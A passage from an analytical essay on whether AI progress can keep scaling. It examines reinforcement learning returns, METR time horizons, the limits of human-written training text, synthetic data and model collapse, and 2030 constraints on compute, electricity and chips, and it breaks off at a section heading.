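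Ivanov separately estimates the contribution of improvements outside pretraining, using open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base models predict text equally well, the index rises by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year, so improvements outside pretraining account for roughly half of that pace. The estimate covers everything developers do after pretraining, including using better data for that stage, and Ivanov cautions that it may not apply to the leading closed models.

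### Signs of smaller returns at OpenAI

For OpenAI, the published losses can be set beside Epoch AI's scores:

| Period | Length | Change in loss | Gain in index | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | 11 months | −0.002 | 18 | 20 |
| o3 to GPT-5.2 | 8 months | −0.014 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 months | −0.060 | 8 | 13 |

The first period includes the jump from introducing reasoning. In the second, pretraining contributed little, but the score rose faster than the old 6 points a year, so the later stages of training were still improving the score, at about half the rate of the first period.

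The third period is harder to explain. Pretraining had recovered and the loss fell four times as much as in the second, but the score rose only slightly faster. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.073 and the score rose by about 13 points. At that ratio, the third period's fall of 0.060 should have raised the score by about 11 points by itself, which is more than the whole gain.

Reinforcement learning may have begun to produce smaller gains, or better prediction may help less when a model can already reason its way to an answer. The second explanation would fit OpenAI's finding that lower loss helps with problems solved without written reasoning. Each score is also uncertain by two or three points, so the difference between 10 and 13 points a year may not be real. Anthropic's results for June to August 2026 make it unlikely that reinforcement learning has run out of gains in general.

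### Curves with a ceiling

Pretraining has had scaling laws since 2020, but for years nobody had a comparable formula for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to supply one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on similar problems held out from training. They varied the design choices one at a time, then combined the best ones in a recipe called ScaleRL.

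A power law didn't suit their results, because the measure was the share of attempts that gave the right answer, which can't exceed 1. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, and $A$ is the ceiling that the rate approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Take the ceiling of 0.61 that they fitted for ScaleRL, and suppose for simplicity that $R_0 = 0.20$ and $B = 1$:

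| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Success rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 24% | |
| 1× | 41% | 17 points |
| 10× | 57% | 17 points |
| 100× | 61% | 3 points |
| 1,000× | 61% | less than 1 point |

The middle of the curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as o1's results did. A developer who has seen only the first three rows could easily expect the next tenfold increase to add another 17 points, when it would add 3.

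When Khatri's team fitted the formula to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the second half followed the extrapolated curve closely. They also found that many design choices, such as how to average the loss over attempts, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling, while a few moved the ceiling itself. Using higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so a run that levels off may be limited by its design choices rather than by reinforcement learning in general.

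Allowing longer reasoning slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling on performance. Using a larger model also raised the ceiling, and a mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore complement each other, and a developer that stopped improving its base models would probably gain less from reinforcement learning.

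The fitted ceiling also applies to only one set of problems. Once a model solves nearly everything it can solve in that set, the developer can add harder problems and start another curve. Many S-curves that start at different times can add up to steady progress, much as sudden drops on separate subtasks added up to a smooth power law in Michaud's experiments. ScaleRL shows that a given reinforcement learning run saturates, but not when developers will run out of useful problems to train on. Its models and compute budgets are also small compared with those of the leading companies.

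### The cheap part comes first

When developers began training reasoning models, reinforcement learning used very little compute compared with pretraining, so they could increase it enormously without spending much more in total. Suppose that pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning starts at 1:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
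| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds little to the total used for training, and the second at most doubles that total. The third adds 900 units, 4.5 times the previous total of 200. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the company's total supply of compute.

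If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same number of points to test scores, progress could slow sharply when compute grows more slowly. A company that multiplies this compute by ten every five months gets 2.4 tenfold increases a year. At 4.1-fold growth a year, the usual rate for training compute, it gets only 0.6, so progress from this source would fall to a quarter of its earlier pace. The cause would be slower growth in compute, but on a chart of test scores it would look the same as a failure of the method.

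According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI, Anthropic and others said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling reinforcement learning at their current rate for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. On that estimate, scaling would slow between early 2026 and early 2027.

No slowdown had appeared in the overall scores by late 2026. The best public score kept rising by 14 points a year through Fable 5 in June, and Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 AECI points between August and November, from 175.8 to 186.3. Pretraining was also improving, which may have hidden a slowdown in reinforcement learning. Better methods could also have gotten more out of the available compute, as they did in pretraining. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how much compute went into reinforcement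 learning for each model, and few companies publish that.

### Is progress being bought with expensive answers?

Toby Ord is more pessimistic about the first gains from reasoning. He compares the slopes of the lines in OpenAI's two charts for o1. Using 100 times as much inference compute typically raises a model's AIME score from about 20% to about 80%. The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so the same improvement would take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

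Ord also argues that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to learn. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information for a whole attempt, which is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Chinchilla's pretraining loss, by contrast, corresponds to 2.8 bits per token. The comparison is rough, since much of what a model could learn from ordinary text is of little use for solving problems, while a reward directly indicates whether an answer worked. But it helps explain why this kind of training takes more compute as tasks get longer.

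Ord concludes from this that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make use of longer reasoning, so a large part of the recent progress comes from using more inference compute. This matters because a developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over all its users, while long reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. If each step forward requires far more reasoning than the last, AI could become able to do a job but still be too expensive to use for it.

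The slopes don't clearly separate the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The inference chart is for a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Without that training, 100 times as many tokens might have helped much less, so some of the gain belongs to both, as with methods that help only in large training runs. The two lines also cover only one model on one mathematics competition, which is weak evidence for a general law. ScaleRL's curves imply that the slope changes as compute increases.

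Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the conclusion for recent progress. A commenter on the post suggests checking this by comparing how fast the inference cost of METR's tasks is doubling with how fast the time horizon is doubling. A model that finishes longer tasks should use more tokens, just as a person who does a longer job charges for more hours. The total bill can therefore rise steeply while the cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same.

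For example, suppose the time horizon doubles every four months and a model starts out costing $2 for each hour of human work it replaces. After a year it can do tasks eight times as long. If the cost per task also doubles every four months, it rises eightfold, and the model still costs $2 per hour of work. If the cost per task doubles every two months, it rises 64-fold, so the model costs $16 per hour after one year and $128 after two. Ord's worry would be justified only in the second case.

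Epoch AI's scores provide some indirect evidence. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models, which use much more inference compute for each answer. On the index, the Pro version scored 0.3 points higher than the ordinary one for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, even the largest gain equals less than three months of progress. Adding more inference to an existing reasoning model evidently can't produce two years of gains.

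The step from little reasoning to a lot makes a bigger difference. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model. The one that reasons before answering scored 144.8 and the one that doesn't scored 139.0, a gap equal to about five months of progress. But developers can take this step only once, and the best score has since risen by much more. Ord's argument seems to me strongest for the jump in late 2024 and weaker for the steady rise since then. Epoch's scores don't include the cost of running each model, so I can't rule out that ordinary models have also become more expensive to run.

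### Time horizons and their limits

METR's time horizon translates ability into something easier to picture than an index. METR first times people doing a large set of software tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls with the time $t$ that a task takes a person:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean the model works for five hours, or that it can do every task of that length.

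METR found in early 2025 that time horizons were doubling every seven months. The doubling time has since fallen to four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. At the faster pace, horizons grow eightfold in a year instead of a little over threefold.

The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose much as METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes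 to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Leading models crossed most of the easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so some of the acceleration that METR measured in 2024 may reflect the tasks more than the models. The easy range can't explain the later progress, though. By late 2025 the longest horizon was about five hours, so models had covered the harder tenfold increase in roughly a year, doubling their horizon every three to four months.

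Since then, models have quickly become too capable for the test to measure precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower, so going from one to the other would take over a year even if horizons doubled every four months.

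The estimate is so imprecise because the test set contained few very long tasks, and Opus 4.6 could do most of them. For many long tasks, METR also had to guess how long a person would need instead of timing someone. On such a test, a slowdown is as hard to detect as an acceleration, because a model twice as capable might solve only one or two more tasks.

METR responded in November 2026 with the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, the exponential trend continues on tasks whose results a program can check. Models did worse at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

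This is roughly what one would expect if reinforcement learning drove much of the recent progress. A program can score a mathematics answer instantly, but the value of a research direction may not become clear for months, and people may disagree about it even then. Reinforcement learning works poorly without a quick and reliable score, so any improvement on tasks that lack one has to carry over from tasks that have one. Neither o1's charts nor ScaleRL's curves measure how much carries over, because both show results on the kind of problem the models had trained on.

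## Will the training data run out?

Reinforcement learning produces much of its own training material, but pretraining needs text that people have already written. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If developers follow Chinchilla's results and split extra compute evenly between a larger network and more text, they need twice as much text every year.

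### What happens when the text stops growing

In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the penalty for limited text is $B/D^{\beta}$, and the number of parameters doesn't appear in it. If the supply of text stops at $D_0$ tokens, then as the network grows the loss approaches

$$L(\infty, D_0) = E + \frac{B}{D_0^{\beta}}$$

A fixed amount of training text sets a second floor on the loss, above the irreducible loss $E$. A larger network makes better use of that text, but it can't learn patterns that hardly ever appear in it.

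With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens leave a text penalty of 0.075, and its 70 billion parameters add 0.081. The table compares a developer who can keep adding text with one who can only enlarge the network:

| Compute | Reducible loss, text and network both grow | Reducible loss, text fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 10× | 0.104 | 0.112 |
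| 100× | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 10,000× | 0.030 | 0.079 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.075 |

After the first tenfold increase in compute, the two developers are almost level, so a data shortage would be easy to miss at first. But with less than a hundred times the compute, the first developer gets below 0.075, which the second can't reach however much compute it uses.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people and forecast when developers would use it up. They have since updated the paper with figures up to 2024. Their estimate goes as follows:

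1. Google's index, their stand-in for the searchable web, holds about 250 billion pages.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives 510 trillion, with a 95% confidence interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.
3. Much of this text is poor. Going by published experiments with filters, they judged that developers could use 10–40% of it once duplicates are gone.
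4. Training on the same text several times makes it worth three to five times as much.

The last two adjustments nearly cancel, which leaves an "effective" stock of about 400 trillion tokens. About 100 trillion of those are distinct, and the rest are repeats.

By 2024, the training sets of notable language models had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, a training set would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. The full forecast, which also allows for limits on compute, gives a median date of 2028 for using all the data, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Training on all of it would take about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. If developers train on five times as many tokens per parameter as is compute-optimal, the data would run out a year earlier.

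The forecast is less uncertain than the estimate of the stock. The upper end of the interval in step 2 is sixteen times the lower end, but when demand grows 2.4-fold a year, sixteen times as much text lasts only about three years longer.

### Training sets in 2026

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, reports 33 trillion for that model. That is about twice as many tokens two years later, while the old trend predicted nearly six times as many. Published training set sizes have fallen behind the forecast. DeepSeek's training set is about a third the size of the estimated stock of distinct, usable text.

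OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders have to estimate it from compute. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the ceiling that McCandlish gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, would use about 18 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. But Patel and Han put the leading models at up to 100 times that ratio, because small models are cheaper to run. At 100 times the ratio, the same compute would use about 180 trillion tokens, more than all the distinct, usable text. Both figures are rough, since the 20-to-1 rule comes from dense networks, but the amount of text needed depends heavily on the ratio, which the companies keep private. A developer that trains small models for a very long time could already be short of text, while one that trains larger models on less text has years left.

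The published losses show no sign of a data shortage. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. However, Pachocki published losses only on code. Models can write code in bulk and programs can test it, so a shortage of human writing would probably show up in those losses last.

Some languages have long been short of training text. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains 130 trillion tokens. If 1.3% of those tokens are Chinese, the archive has under 2 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering. A filtered collection may hold around 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. Models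 can apply much of what they learn in English to other languages, so the gaps are probably worst in local knowledge.

### Reading the same text again

The cheapest response is to train on the same text more than once. Each pass through the whole collection is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how quickly repeated text loses its value. They replaced $D$ in Chinchilla's formula with an effective amount of text,

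$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^{*}$ is a constant that they estimated at about 15. This gives:

| Passes | Worth this many passes of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. Computer code can also supplement scarce text. When Python made up as much as half of the training data, average scores on 19 language tasks did not fall. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore suggest doubling a collection of text by adding code, then training on it four times, which gives eight times as many training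 tokens as one pass through the original collection.

Their formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition, because it allows the benefit to fade but never to turn into harm. In their experiments, some models got worse partway through training, including those that made 44 passes through the data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly, by finding how much new text would give the same loss. A second pass was worth 87–102% as much as new text. By four or five passes, the average repeated token was worth half as much as a new one, though models with 300 training tokens per parameter took about ten passes to reach that point.

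They also found that a fixed collection limits how large a model can usefully be. With half a billion distinct tokens, they predict the lowest loss from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes. Beyond that, they predict that extra compute raises the loss, however the developer divides it between model size and passes. With a fixed collection of a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If this pattern holds at larger scales, developers of very large models will benefit less from repeating their data.

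Chai and Xiong used only one training recipe, though, and a different recipe can move the limit. Kim and colleagues asked what a developer should do with unlimited compute and only 200 million tokens. With an ordinary recipe, the loss eventually rose as they added passes or parameters, because the models were memorising the text. Two old techniques helped, weight decay and ensembling. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which discourages memorising, and the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount of it. Ensembling averages the predictions of separately trained models. The models learn somewhat different things from the same text, so the averaged prediction is better than any single model's.

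| Recipe | Lowest loss on 200 million tokens | New text the ordinary recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the best number of passes | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3× |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.2× |

The last two rows are extrapolations to unlimited compute. The team did train an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, which gave the same improvement as having 3.75 times as much text. Running several models for every answer takes a lot of compute, but the team trained a single small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

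The second floor therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the text. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the same proportional gain at larger scales, though that is a long extrapolation. If they are right, a fivefold gain would cover a little over two years of growth in demand, assuming demand doubles each year. Achieving that gain would also use up compute much faster than ordinary training does.

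### Using the text that filters discard

Filters discard most web text. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used collection, keeps only 1–2% of the raw text it starts from. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared repeating filtered text with training on all of the text. It trained models of many sizes on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same sample, for as long as more training helped. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the raw text.

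Large models could even learn from text that looks worthless. The team added web pages with the words in random order to the training data, and with enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better than it did without them. The exception was the model given the most scrambled text, which hadn't caught up when training stopped. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". Text that is well written but false would probably do more harm, although a small check found far more pages supporting correct answers to exam questions than contradicting them.

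The usable share of the web therefore grows with the size of the training run, whereas step 3 of the forecast assumes it is fixed. It may grow too slowly to help soon. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on 240 trillion tokens of raw Common Crawl would beat training on a moderately filtered version at around $10^{30}$ FLOP, 20 times the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock to run out. The 240-trillion-token estimate extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Before reaching that scale, developers can gradually loosen their filters, which should stretch the supply somewhat.

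### Text written by models

Models can also write training text, and they can produce enough of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. It is less clear whether a model can learn anything useful from such text, since a model can't write down facts it never learned.

Synthetic data can clearly help when something checks it. A program can discard wrong proofs or failing code, so the remaining text is better than what the model usually writes. AlphaGeometry, a system for olympiad geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples. Most writing can't be checked this way, but Kim and colleagues found a gain even without a check. They had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million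 tokens. The new model outperformed the first and about matched the loss predicted for an infinitely large network with strong weight decay. The generated text added no new facts, so they suspect that the procedure works like an ensemble, combining what two separately trained models learn from the same text.

The best-known warning about synthetic text is model collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises the finding, reported in *Nature* in 2024 by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, that models gradually lose information about the real data when each generation learns from the output of the one before. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which the model is a bell curve. Suppose someone fits a bell curve to 100 measurements, draws 100 new numbers from it, fits another curve to those, and so on. The standard estimate of the variance is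 on average 1% too small each time, so the expected variance falls to 37% of the original after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500.

Rare patterns in language disappear in the same way. A phrase that occurs once in a million tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a million-token sample, and a model trained only on that sample cannot learn it. If larger models improve by learning ever rarer patterns, collapse removes the patterns they would have learned next.

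The main reply is that nobody has to throw the human text away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse doesn't occur when synthetic text accumulates alongside the original data instead of replacing it. The reason is easiest to see in linear regression, where a straight-line formula takes the place of the language model. If each generation replaces the data, the errors add up, and after $n$ generations the error is $n$ times that of the first. If the data accumulate, generation $i$ contributes only one part in $i$ of the total, and the error grows as

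$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < 1.65$$

so it never reaches even twice the original error.

Other researchers are less reassured. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites one result in which collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse unless fresh real data keep arriving. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that keeping enough real data is critical. The disagreement is partly about what to compare. A model trained on a mixture may do worse than one trained on the same amount of purely human text, but still do better than one trained on only the human part of the mixture. A developer who has run out of human text can only choose between the mixture and its human part, and Kim's experiment supports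 using the mixture. But the experiment covered only one generation, so it doesn't show what happens after many.

Accidental collapse looks avoidable for now, because developers can keep their older collections and filter the new ones. For example, DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated pages for this reason. But Jassem (2026) reports in *Creeping AI* that about one in three new web pages showed signs of AI generation by September 2026. The supply of new human text may therefore be growing even more slowly than the web itself.

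### Pictures, private messages and paid writers

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its videos to 1,350 trillion. They consider that too little to prevent a shortage, and it isn't clear how much training on video improves a model's writing or mathematics. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a thousand trillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. Using private messages would seriously violate people's privacy, and no single company holds them all.

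Books are better written, but there aren't enough of them. AI companies have been ordering used books in batches of 1,000 to 1 million, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article from China. At 100,000 tokens a book, a million books contain 100 billion tokens, or 0.3% of DeepSeek's training set. Developers also can't afford to pay people to write the rest. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paying experts makes more sense for small amounts of material on subjects the web covers poorly.

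### How a shortage would show

The leading companies don't say how much of their training text is synthetic, how they make it, or how often they repeat the rest. Patel and Han consider it obvious that the companies use synthetic text widely, but they did not test whether it can replace new human text. They write that if its benefits are limited, the main source of past progress in pretraining will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

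If language models fell further short of a scaling law as they grew, the cause could be poor tuning rather than a lack of text. A developer could tell which by keeping the model and compute fixed and replacing some of the repeated or synthetic text with human text held back from training. If the loss is then clearly lower, the model was short of human text. If it hardly changes, the repeated or synthetic text is good enough for now. The loss should be measured on recent human writing on many subjects, not only code.

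## How long can computing power, energy and spending keep growing?

Under the scaling laws, each halving of the reducible loss takes roughly a hundred times as much compute. To keep halving it, developers must keep multiplying the chips, electricity and money they use, as well as the text. If any of these stops growing fast enough, progress will slow even though the laws still hold.

### How fast the inputs are growing

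Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of compute in frontier training runs at fivefold a year since 2020. The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates for the things a training run depends on:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in a frontier training run | 5× | 1.4 years |
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5× | 1.8 years |
| Capacity of the largest AI data center | 3.3× | 1.9 years |
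| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| Electric power for a frontier training run | more than 2× | under 3.3 years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 years |
| Length of a frontier training run | 1.4× | 6.8 years |

Multiplying the growth in spending (3.5×) by the growth in chip performance per dollar (1.49×) gives about 5.2×, which accounts for the first row. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth in compute came from higher spending and about a quarter from chips that do more per dollar.

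Developers have also increased the computing power used in training by running chips for longer. But after about nine months, a developer would do better to start again with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep computing power growing at the same rate.

The trends in the first and fourth rows can't both continue for long. Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only while they use a small part of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Suppose they started at 25% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold. Their share would be 40% in 2026, 64% in 2027 and just over 100% in 2028, so their growth would have to slow before then.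 Epoch AI also warns of this limit. To avoid the slowdown, the industry would have to speed up construction that already costs nearly $1 trillion a year.

Training also uses chips that could otherwise serve customers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### A forecast from 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* asked whether compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

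| Constraint | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power spread over several sites | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chips | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Latency | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times its estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, and about as big a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chips.

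The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, though developers may well have trained larger models without announcing it. If that is still the largest run at the end of 2026, training compute must grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach the forecast by the end of 2030. This is within the range of 4 to 6 that Epoch AI gives for past growth, but it leaves little room for growth to slow. The forecast covers only what is feasible, and Epoch AI left open whether companies would pay for it.

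### Electricity and the neighbours

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP from a model that Meta trained in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, which makes 27 megawatts in total. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and the run to last three times as long, so

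$$27\ \text{MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 6\ \text{GW}$$

This is only about half a percent of US generating capacity, but getting that much power to one place is difficult. The country's largest power plant, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts. A company could divide the training run among data centers in several regions, and Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied company could gather about 8 gigawatts this way.

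In a later study, Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest AI data centers are approaching one gigawatt in late 2026. If their power capacity doubled every year, it would pass 6 gigawatts in mid-2029.

So supplying enough power for the forecast still looks feasible, but construction takes time. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI allowed three to five years for a company to add a large new power supply. Much of the electricity for a 2030 run must therefore come from projects that companies have already started or will start in 2027. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's April 2025 projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought companies could probably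 get the chips and money for it, but was less sure about the power.

Companies also need permission to build data centers. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution.

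It is too soon to see the effect in construction figures. The measures cover only a few dozen towns, so developers can build elsewhere. But sites with a gigawatt of available power are rare, and losing one could delay a project by much of the two years it takes to build. Other power companies can also oppose projects. When Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal avoided the shared costs of the grid.

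### Chips and latency

Chips look like less of a problem than they did in 2024. Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI calculated that 100 million of them could carry out a run of $9 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, so the forecast run would need about 22 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips alone, twice as many as in the previous quarter. If those shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, as overall AI chip sales have, they will total 22 million in less than a year and a half. No single training run will get all of them, but factories can evidently make enough.

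The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. An H100 does about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second at low precision. If the chips average 40% of that speed for nine months, or $2.4 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, Colossus 2 could complete a run of

$$1.5 \times 10^{6} \times 2 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2.4 \times 10^{7} \approx 3 \times 10^{28}\ \text{FLOP}$$

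That is nearly 60 times Grok 4's training run and about a seventh of the 2030 forecast. Hardware capacity far exceeds what the largest disclosed training run used, partly because companies also need it to run experiments and serve customers.

Meta's Hyperion is one sign that data centers may grow more slowly. It should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but the record for the largest data center would reach about 6 million by then if it kept doubling every seven months. Another company may open a larger one first.

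Latency limits how quickly a training run can finish, however many chips it uses. In each step, the computation has to pass through the network's layers one after another and then back again, and the chips lose time exchanging results. A developer can process more tokens in each step, but beyond a certain number the extra tokens improve the parameters less and less, so the run needs more steps instead.

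A training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP that used Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter would train a network of about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. That is twice the effective stock of human text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated, so the developer would also need other data. With 60 million tokens per step, training would take nearly 14 million steps. For the run to finish in nine months, each step could last no more than 1.7 seconds.

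Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the latency limit would allow 15 times as much computation as the forecast training run and 6,000 times as much as Grok 4's. Unless the estimate is badly wrong, a shortage of electricity, data or money will stop developers long before latency does.

### Who is paying

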